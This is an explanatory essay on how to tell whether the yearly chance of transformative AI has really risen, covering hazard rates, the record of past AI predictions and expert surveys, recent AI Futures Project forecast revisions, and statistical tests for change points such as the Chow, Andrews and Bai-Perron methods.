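# Detecting a Real Rise in the Yearly Chance of Transformative AI

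## What a yearly chance of transformative AI is, and what a rise in it means

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. People have said for decades that it is close, so one more such statement is weak evidence. A more useful question is whether the chance of it arriving in any given year has gone up. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

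### What counts as the event

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of several ways. It might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might be able to do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main driver of such a transition.

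This definition sets a high bar. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. The threshold is also unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), agreed that comparing AI with past revolutions gives a more specific definition than others do, but found it far from obvious what it would mean for better-than-human job performance to produce change on that scale.

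A hazard rate needs an event with a date, but the arrival of transformative AI is blurry. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the approach to advanced AI with hikers climbing through a cloud, who cannot name the moment they entered it but later agree that they are above it. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Other forecasters use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something like human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists some based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give dates many years apart, and their yearly chances are comparable only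 if they use the same milestone.

### The hazard rate and the chance of no arrival

The Princeton lecturer Germán Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, defines the hazard in a given period as a conditional probability: the chance that the event happens then, provided it has not happened before. To get through several years without the event, the world has to get through the first, then the second, and so on. The chance of reaching the end of year n with no arrival, which statisticians call the survival function, is therefore a product:

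S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. With hazards of 2%, 4% and 6%, the chance that transformative AI does not arrive in the first three years is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94, or 88.4%, so the chance that it does is 11.6%.

If time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, the hazard becomes a rate λ(t), and the product becomes an exponential, as Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives:

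S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx)

The integral is the cumulative hazard, the total risk that has built up by time t. A yearly chance h corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − h), so 5% a year is a rate of 0.0513. The chance and the rate are nearly equal when both are small.

Neither formula assumes that transformative AI must come eventually. Rodríguez points out that demographers can calculate marriage rates even though some people never marry. An event is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard grows without limit. If the cumulative hazard levels off, the hazard is still meaningful, but the average waiting time is not.

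The formulas also convert different kinds of forecasts into yearly hazards, so they can be compared. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A 10% chance over 20 years is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year.

### A constant hazard

Suppose the hazard is 5% every year. The median arrival time is about 13.5 years away, because the chance of no arrival by then is 0.95^13.5, or about one half. There is about a 60% chance that ten years pass without arrival. If they do, the hazard is still 5%, so the median is again about 13.5 years away.

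A forecaster who said "about 14 years" a decade ago and says "about 14 years" today has not necessarily made a mistake. If the yearly chance of transformative AI stays constant, the median arrival date moves back a year with each year that passes without it. But a forecaster who always gives a median of two years implies a yearly chance of 29%, which soon becomes implausible if transformative AI doesn't arrive.

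| What the forecaster says every year | Implied yearly hazard | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 14 years" (13.5) | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| "Five years" | 13% | 25% | 6% |
| "Two years" | 29% | 3% | 0.1% |

The "two years" forecaster's only defense is that the hazard was low until now and has just jumped to 29%. This is coherent, but the forecaster must then admit that the earlier forecasts were wrong and give evidence that something changed.

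### How a hazard can change

The hazard can rise in a single step. If a research breakthrough moved it from 2% to 10% a year, the median wait would drop from 34 years to less than seven. After the step, the hazard would again look constant, at 10%.

The hazard can also climb steadily. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year. At the outset, the median arrival time is a little over 11 years away. If ten years pass without transformative AI, the median is then only five years away, because the remaining hazards start at 11% and keep rising. Karnofsky suggested something similar for great transitions in general, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions each sped up innovation and growth, and so each arguably raised the background chance of another.

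The yearly chance can also rise and then fall. The Forethought essay reproduces the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It implied a 28% chance of arrival during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Each figure is a share of the total probability, and dividing it by the probability still left when the term begins gives the hazard for that term. The 35% becomes 35/72, or 49%, and the 13% becomes 13/37, or 35%. Allowing for the first term being partly over, the yearly hazard is roughly 11% in the first term, 15% in the second and 10% in the third.

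The share falls by almost two thirds between the second term and the third, but the yearly hazard calculated from it falls by only one third. Even a constant hazard gives a forecast curve that slopes downwards from the first year, because transformative AI can first arrive in a later year only if it hasn't already arrived. The peak of someone's forecast therefore need not be the year in which they think the hazard is highest.

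In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives one reason the yearly chance of transformative AI might fall. Part of the early growth in computing power for AI came from companies spending more and moving existing chip capacity over to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. If progress depends on that growth, the yearly chance may shrink once the growth slows.

### Hazard, belief and talk

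The hazard depends on the state of the world, including what researchers know, what hardware they have, and how hard the remaining problems are. Nobody observes it directly. Forecasters report their beliefs about it, and those beliefs can change while the hazard stays the same.

An estimate of the yearly chance of AGI can change while the chance itself stays the same. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving, treats each year since the start of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), stresses that the estimated probability of AGI next year is a belief about p, not p itself. Suppose the initial estimate is 1 in 100 and a hundred years then pass without success. A forecaster who held the estimate loosely should now say 1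 in 200, while one who held it ten times more firmly should say 1 in 110. Both estimates fell, though p never changed in the model. Davidson describes his own probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

The same caution applies when beliefs move the other way. According to the Forethought essay, the average forecast of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The hazard may have risen steeply, or it may have been higher all along than forecasters thought, and they found out. The forecasts alone cannot show which happened. The difference hardly matters to a government deciding how urgently to prepare, but it is crucial for anyone who wants to know whether something in the world changed.

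Talk about imminent AI is an even less direct measure of the hazard. The amount of it depends on how many of the people talking work in the field, what they are selling and what newspapers will print. Talk also leaves out uncertainty. Kokotajlo's forecast peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In the Forethought essay, Ord worries that a single named year will pass without transformative AI and that the public will then dismiss everyone who mentioned it. If so, talk could fall sharply in a year when the hazard had stayed the same or risen.

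### Why the hazard needs proxies

The hazard of a common event can be estimated by counting. Insurers, for example, count deaths among people of a given age and divide by the number alive. Transformative AI has never happened, so counting gives an estimate of zero, which cannot be right unless transformative AI is impossible.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Epoch AI applies it to the 65 years from 1956 to 2021, counting from the Dartmouth conference, the usual founding date of AI research. This gives 1/67, or about 1.5% a year. But at the time of the conference, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

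The answer Laplace's rule gives also depends on how long each trial is. Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The one who counts the decade as a single trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while the one who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. To remove the discrepancy, they propose that after T years without an event, the chance of t more quiet years is 1/(1 + t/T). For the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, this gives a 50% chance of another 70 years without AGI.

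Whatever formula it uses, the method lowers its estimate of the yearly chance after each year without transformative AI, and only the arrival of transformative AI can raise it. It therefore cannot detect a rise in the yearly chance beforehand. Davidson's report partly avoids this problem by counting growth in computing power and research effort as well as years.

Quiet years also do little to distinguish one modest hazard from another. A single quiet year has a probability of 95% under a hazard of 5% and 90% under a hazard of 10%, so it barely helps in choosing between them. It would take 43 quiet years in a row to favour the lower hazard by ten to one. If the hazard had doubled to 10%, the event would probably have arrived within seven years, long before the record could show the doubling.

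The evidence therefore has to come from proxies, which are quantities that people can measure now and that plausibly move with the hazard, such as test scores, computing power or money spent. Survival analysis has a standard way to use them. In the model that Rodríguez presents, following the statistician David Cox, the logarithm of the odds of the event in a given year is a baseline plus a coefficient times the measured quantity. To relate blood pressure to heart attacks, researchers estimate the coefficient from thousands of patients, some of whom have heart attacks. We can observe only one world, and transformative AI has not arrived in it, so no data set can supply the coefficient and researchers have to argue for a value.

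Those linking arguments are often missing. Ord complains that models repeatedly go from weak to near-perfect scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, without anyone learning how many further tests lie between them and AGI. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he raises the same problem about METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Even if that trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. Such trends are still informative, since a model that can do a week's work unaided is surely closer to Karnofsky's threshold than one that can do only a minute's. But a sharp break in a proxy shows a sharp break in the hazard only as far as the argument linking them holds.

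### How much a piece of evidence should count

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the probability of the evidence if the hazard has risen, divided by the probability of the evidence if it has not. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the hazard has risen by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the yearly chance of transformative AI has recently risen. A well-known commentator then announces that transformative AI is near. He has said this every January for years, and there is a 98% chance that he would say it whether or not anything had changed. The likelihood ratio is 98/98, or 1, so the estimate stays at 20%. The same applies to a sceptic who declares every January that nothing is happening. Sevilla and Erdil state the limiting case in a discussion of historical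 records: "An event of probability 1 carries no information".

Few commentators ignore the facts completely. Suppose one would speak up in 99% of the years that follow a real rise and in 96% of other years. If he speaks up, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, which raises a 20% probability of a real rise to 20.5%. His silence would be stronger evidence, because it has a probability of 1% after a rise and 4% otherwise. That ratio of one quarter would lower the 20% to about 6%.

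Suppose a measured series breaks upwards, and that such a break would appear in 60% of cases after a real rise in the yearly chance and in 10% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of a real rise go from 1:4 to 6:4, and its probability goes from 20% to 60%. If such breaks appeared half the time when the yearly chance hadn't changed, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise only to 23%. Even a striking break is weak evidence if it often appears without a real rise, and the only way to find out how often it does is to look at earlier occasions.

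## The record of claims that AI is near

Researchers began predicting human-level AI within decades almost as soon as the field existed, and the dates they gave passed without it. How much that record should count against a new claim depends on how steadily people made such predictions and whether their dates changed in response to events.

### The early claims

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave an address, written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, claiming that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He gave no date for machines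 that could handle the whole range of problems humans work on, saying only that they would come in "a visible future". The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

Burck's 1964 Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Simon still stood by his predictions with three years left before the deadline. Marvin Minsky of MIT was less definite. His 1961 paper, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described an era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines but gave no date. By 1964 he had told Burck that computers would be smarter than men in many ways within thirty years. He also thought a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, or might never come if researchers loafed.

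In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design its own successors would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced his statements to their sources. Good's date moved sixteen years later between the two guesses. If he had assumed the same constant yearly chance both times, it would have moved only eight years, so he had lowered his estimate of that chance. If his guesses were medians, the estimate fell from about 4.2% to about 2.8%.

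Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the early hype. They often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed an even more famous prediction to Minsky, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

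Not everyone in the field thought AI was close. Muehlhauser reproduces a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. By his account, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. So claims that AI is near have come in waves, and the public record overstates how many researchers agreed with them.

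### What the collections of predictions show

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study these claims together. It uses a database of 257 predictions made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% date if the predictor gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. He had to use judgement on phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

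The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The usual explanation, which Armstrong and Sotala give, is that a date about twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's current career.

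They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that point. AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, re-analyzed the predictions in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts notes that the pattern might still hold for mind uploading, which could save the predictor's life.

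The most quoted result of the 2012 study, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the database had no column for expertise. The column used for the comparison recorded how a prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of the options. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that this must have happened.

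Armstrong redid the chart with people sorted by field. The share predicting AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working on general AI, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The samples are small, but predictions still cluster in that range in every group except the last.

Before re-analysing the database, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It then recorded two dates where possible: the latest year by which a person thought AI was less likely than not to arrive, and the earliest by which they thought it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037. The six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic, putting AI less than 30 years away, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the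 time. Otherwise, the predicted time until AI barely changed, and predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions.

People who volunteer predictions are also not typical of their field. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People who expect a field to succeed soon are also more likely to enter it, and AI Impacts suspects that this makes AI experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades. Muehlhauser estimated that about 70% of the collection came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and from people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, so its 65 predictions amount to far fewer than 65 independent opinions.

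### Why "always twenty years away" is weaker evidence than it looks

Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of time horizons as the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short predictions fail first. If people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had split evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, six of the nine groups of predictions would have failed by the end of 2010. Half of those six would be ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. So if the failures look like the whole collection, the recent predictions must differ from the old ones.

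Forecasts can keep putting human-level AI the same number of years away without being mistaken, because a constant yearly chance of its arrival implies a constant median wait. At 3.4% a year, the median is twenty years away and the chance of going sixty years without human-level AI is one in eight, so sixty years without it would hardly refute the estimate.

Such predictions are still poor evidence of a change because they keep placing AI about the same number of years away. AI Impacts points out that if people give similar answers over several decades, they may not be using information about their surroundings, which changed a great deal in that time. A prediction of "about twenty years" would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Predictions are informative when they change in response to evidence.

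### How the expert surveys moved

Surveys that repeat a question show changes in forecasts better than scattered statements do. Katja Grace has led the largest series, which asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave an even chance of this by about 2061. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2047.

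The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so the respondents had new evidence. But the 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, and most of its respondents were different people.

The wording of a survey question affects the forecasts at least as much as the year it is asked. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of every occupation at 2116, almost seventy years after the automation of every task, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. A 2019 follow-up by another team changed the definitions, so *2022 AI expert survey results* treats most of its data as not comparable. A member of the 2019 team replied that they had asked the 2016 participants the original question again.

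*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts by experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in prediction contests) of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, so its dates do not reflect later measurements.

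### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its changes of mind more fully than anyone else. Its scenario *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, described AI that automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the other authors' medians were later still. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, though most readers took the title as the forecast.

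| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | not given |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | not given |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | not given |
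| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones in the table differ. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when the company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability expected once AI does the research. The move from 2028 to late 2029 is larger than it appears because an Automated Coder should arrive before an intelligence explosion.

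The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the April forecasts had earlier dates. METR had revised its time horizon series, which measures how long a task AI can complete, and new models continued its fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. That change came from his judgement of what the measurements mean rather than from a measurement, but it can move the forecast as much as a real acceleration would.

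In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their dates became only slightly earlier, but they felt "somewhat more confident". They also settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of them had allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, and some had not.

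That confidence lasted less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This suggests that the model, the estimate, or both were wrong. The group accepts that the model was wrong and has offered several tentative explanations of where it failed.

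### Testing whether a forecast moves reasonably

Forecasters can look unreliable if they change their dates several times and stubborn if they never do. Probability theory provides a way to test their forecasts without knowing who was right.

A rational forecast has no predictable drift. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance of occurring. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, two economists, derived a second condition in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). For a yes-or-no question with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, the two must match on average:

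expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

If p₀ is the current forecast and p₁ is the next one, both sides equal E[p₁²] − p₀² because the average of p₁ is p₀.

If a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030, her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

1. A new set of test results is equally likely to raise her forecast to 30% or lower it to 10%. Either way the movement is 0.1² = 0.01. Her uncertainty becomes 0.21 or 0.09, which averages 0.15, so it falls by 0.01 on average.
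2. The results are good, and she is at 30%. A harder trial will, with equal chances, either raise her to 60% or rule the milestone out. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Her uncertainty goes from 0.21 to either 0.24 or zero, an average of 0.12, so it falls by 0.09.
3. The trial succeeds, and she waits at 60% for the answer. With probability 0.6 she moves up by 0.4, and with probability 0.4 she moves down by 0.6. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is exactly the uncertainty she had left.

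By contrast, a forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40% and then to 70% has a movement of 0.34, but his uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, so he has learned little for how much he changed his mind. One such history could be bad luck, but if his forecasts behave this way over dozens of questions, he is overreacting to news.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the no-drift condition to AI in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). People who expect to see more capable systems, and to become much more worried when they do, should be more worried already. The same reasoning applies to predicted dates. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 5%, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the next two years of progress will raise his estimate to 30%. His estimate today should be at least 15%, even if it would otherwise fall to zero.

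Both conditions apply to the probability of a fixed event, not to median dates, which move later each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive, even under a constant hazard. The probability of arrival by a fixed date also falls in those years. With a 5% yearly hazard, the chance of arrival within ten years is 40%, and after one year without arrival, the chance of arrival by the same date is 37%. Including the 5% chance that AI arrived during that year, the average is still 40%. People looking back from a world without transformative AI see only the case in which the probability fell, so sound forecasts would also have produced some of the slippage in old predictions.

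### Applying the test to the recent forecasts

Kokotajlo's dates in the AI Futures Project's sequence moved later twice and then earlier three times, so they show no steady drift. The median went from 2027 to late 2029 and back to 2027, which looks a little like the forecaster who swings back and forth. But a median of 2027 is a much stronger claim the second time. In 2024 it was about three years away, which implies a yearly chance of roughly 20%, compared with about 50% or more at the end of 2026.

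In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave at most a 27% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In November the group's published range was 35–65%. By a rough calculation, even a rise to the top of that range would not be suspicious. A rational forecast has no predictable drift, so its chance of ever going from 27% to 65% is at most 27/65, or 42%. Part of the rise may not be a change of belief, because forecasts that assume no slowdown give earlier dates than forecasts that allow for one.

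The test is even weaker for the Superhuman AI Researcher, because Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and any single move from 50% satisfies Augenblick and Rabin's equation exactly. One forecasting group, with a handful of revisions and changing milestones, cannot provide enough data to show whether it overreacts. The surveys are even less suitable, because they report dates from a changing group of people rather than one person's successive probabilities.

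### Old claims and new measurements

Able people who knew the field well, Simon among them, confidently gave dates that turned out to be decades too early. Volunteered predictions tend to be early, and the people who make them often come from the same small circles. Sceptics therefore have good reason to think that when another well-placed researcher says AI is a few years away, he might have said so even if it were not.

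The case for taking recent claims more seriously rests on how they changed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, even though it is known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Forecasters who have reported evidence against their own thesis are more informative when they later report evidence for it. The group also treats other people's claims sensibly. In April it gave slight weight to company researchers who expected automated coding soon, because if no one at the companies had expected it, that would have been strong evidence against an early date.

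However, agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them follow the same few data series, especially METR's. If a hundred people move their forecasts earlier after reading one METR report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report.

The failed predictions of the 1960s give much less reason to doubt that report than to doubt the people citing it. Simon's chess prediction is evidence about how often confident experts are wrong, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a measured rate of progress appears to double when nothing has changed. METR's figure has other weaknesses. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is a guess. How much weight the figure deserves depends on how large those errors are and on how often similar measurements have jumped without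 a lasting change.

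## How change-point methods detect a shift

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed implies a change point, a date when the process behind a series of measurements changes. Statisticians developed most tests for change points for use on factory production lines and economic data. Some tests are used to check a finished series, such as fifty years of economic figures, for a break. Others are for people who receive one value at a time, such as factory inspectors or anyone following AI releases, and have to decide after each one whether to raise an alarm.

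### A break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a date the analyst has already chosen. For example, an analyst with hypothetical scores for 20 successive AI models could test for a break midway through the series, when developers adopted a new training method.

1. Fit one straight line to all 20 points and add up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. This total is the residual sum of squares (RSS). Say it is 30.
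2. Fit one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it. Say the two totals are 12 and 8.
3. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so compare the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2p)]

RSS₀ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the same quantity for the two separate lines, n is the number of points, and p is the number of coefficients in each line, here 2 (an intercept and a slope). F is (10/2) / (20/16), or 4.0. If there were no break, F would be 4.0 or higher about 4% of the time, so an analyst using the usual 5% level would report a break.

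The 4% figure holds only if the series follows a straight line when nothing has changed, and the noise around that line is normally distributed, independent from one model to the next and equally large on both sides of the date. The analyst must also have chosen the date without looking at the scores. Someone who picks a date because the chart seems to bend there has in effect tried every date and kept the one with the strongest apparent shift.

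### A break at an unknown date

The economist Richard Quandt suggested running the test for a break at every plausible date and taking the largest result. That result is usually larger than the result at a single date chosen in advance, so it needs a higher threshold. The usual statistical tables don't give this threshold because the break date appears in the model only if there was a break, as Andrews (1993) explains in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

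Andrews worked out the thresholds for a statistic that is roughly p × F, which is 8.0 in the example. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum with the same title, gives more accurate values from 100,000 simulations. For two coefficients, the 5% threshold is 5.97 if the analyst tests only the midpoint of the series, 11.72 if the search covers the middle 70%, and 12.80 if it covers the middle 90%. A result of 8.0 is therefore good evidence of a break if the analyst chose the date in advance, but if it is the largest result from a search of the middle 70%, it is below even the 10% threshold of 10.00.

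These thresholds are easy to get wrong. The corrigendum corrects the original values for eight coefficients, which were so low that tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had one of 8.4%. The thresholds also assume a long series and predictors without a trend, but the predictor in a trend line is the date, which always increases. With 20 models, simulation is safer. This means generating thousands of artificial series from a single straight line with the same amount of noise as the real data, searching each for its largest test result, and counting how often that result exceeds the real one.

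Searching over all possible dates also makes small breaks harder to find. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, tests based on the largest result are much less likely to detect a real break than tests that average the results over all dates. The average test is the best choice when the change is small, but it does not give a date for the break.

### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss two. If progress speeds up for a year and then returns to its old rate, a single split may fit little better than no split at all. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for this problem in the 1990s. For m breaks, it finds the set of dates that minimises the total

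RSS(segment 1) + RSS(segment 2) + … + RSS(segment m + 1)

Trying every combination of dates takes too long for a long series, but most combinations share segments, so the computer calculates the RSS of each segment only once. A series of 40 points has at most 820 segments. The computer then finds the best single split of every stretch that starts at the first point, and uses those results to find the best two splits, then the best three, and so on.

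Adding breaks always reduces the total squared error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Perron's sequential procedure starts with no breaks and tests for one at an unknown date. If the test finds a break, the analyst splits the series there and tests each part for a further break, using a threshold that rises with the number of parts. The procedure stops when no part yields a significant result.

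The method can allow for different noise levels in different segments. It requires a minimum length for each segment, commonly 15% of the series. In a series of 20 models, that is three points, so noise can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to a segment that short.

### Segmented regression and BIC

The Chow test lets the second line start anywhere, so the fitted series can jump as well as bend. Segmented regression joins the lines at the break:

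y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the break date. The last term is zero until τ and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The slope ratio, the growth rate after the break divided by the rate before it, is (b + c)/b. The computer tries many values of τ, fits a, b and c for each, and keeps the combination with the smallest RSS.

Analysts often compare such a model with a plain line by means of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

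BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + q·ln(n)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the sum of two terms. The first falls as a model's fit improves, and the second is a penalty that rises with the number of quantities the analyst estimated, including the break date. The model with the lower BIC is better.

| Model | Estimated quantities (q) | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 30 | 14.1 |
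| One line with a bend | 4 | 22 | 13.9 |
| Two separate lines | 5 | 20 | 15.0 |

The bend, which represents an acceleration, has the lowest BIC, but it is only slightly better supported than the straight line. Half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and that ratio is only 1.1 here. Someone who thought an acceleration 20% likely should now think it about 22% likely.

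BIC assumes independent, normally distributed noise and a fairly long series. It also treats the break date as an ordinary coefficient, but the fit can change abruptly when the date moves past a data point, so some statisticians use a larger penalty.

### Watching a series as it arrives

All these methods assume that the analyst tests only once. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every new model will eventually find a break in pure noise. Methods for live monitoring control how often these false alarms happen.

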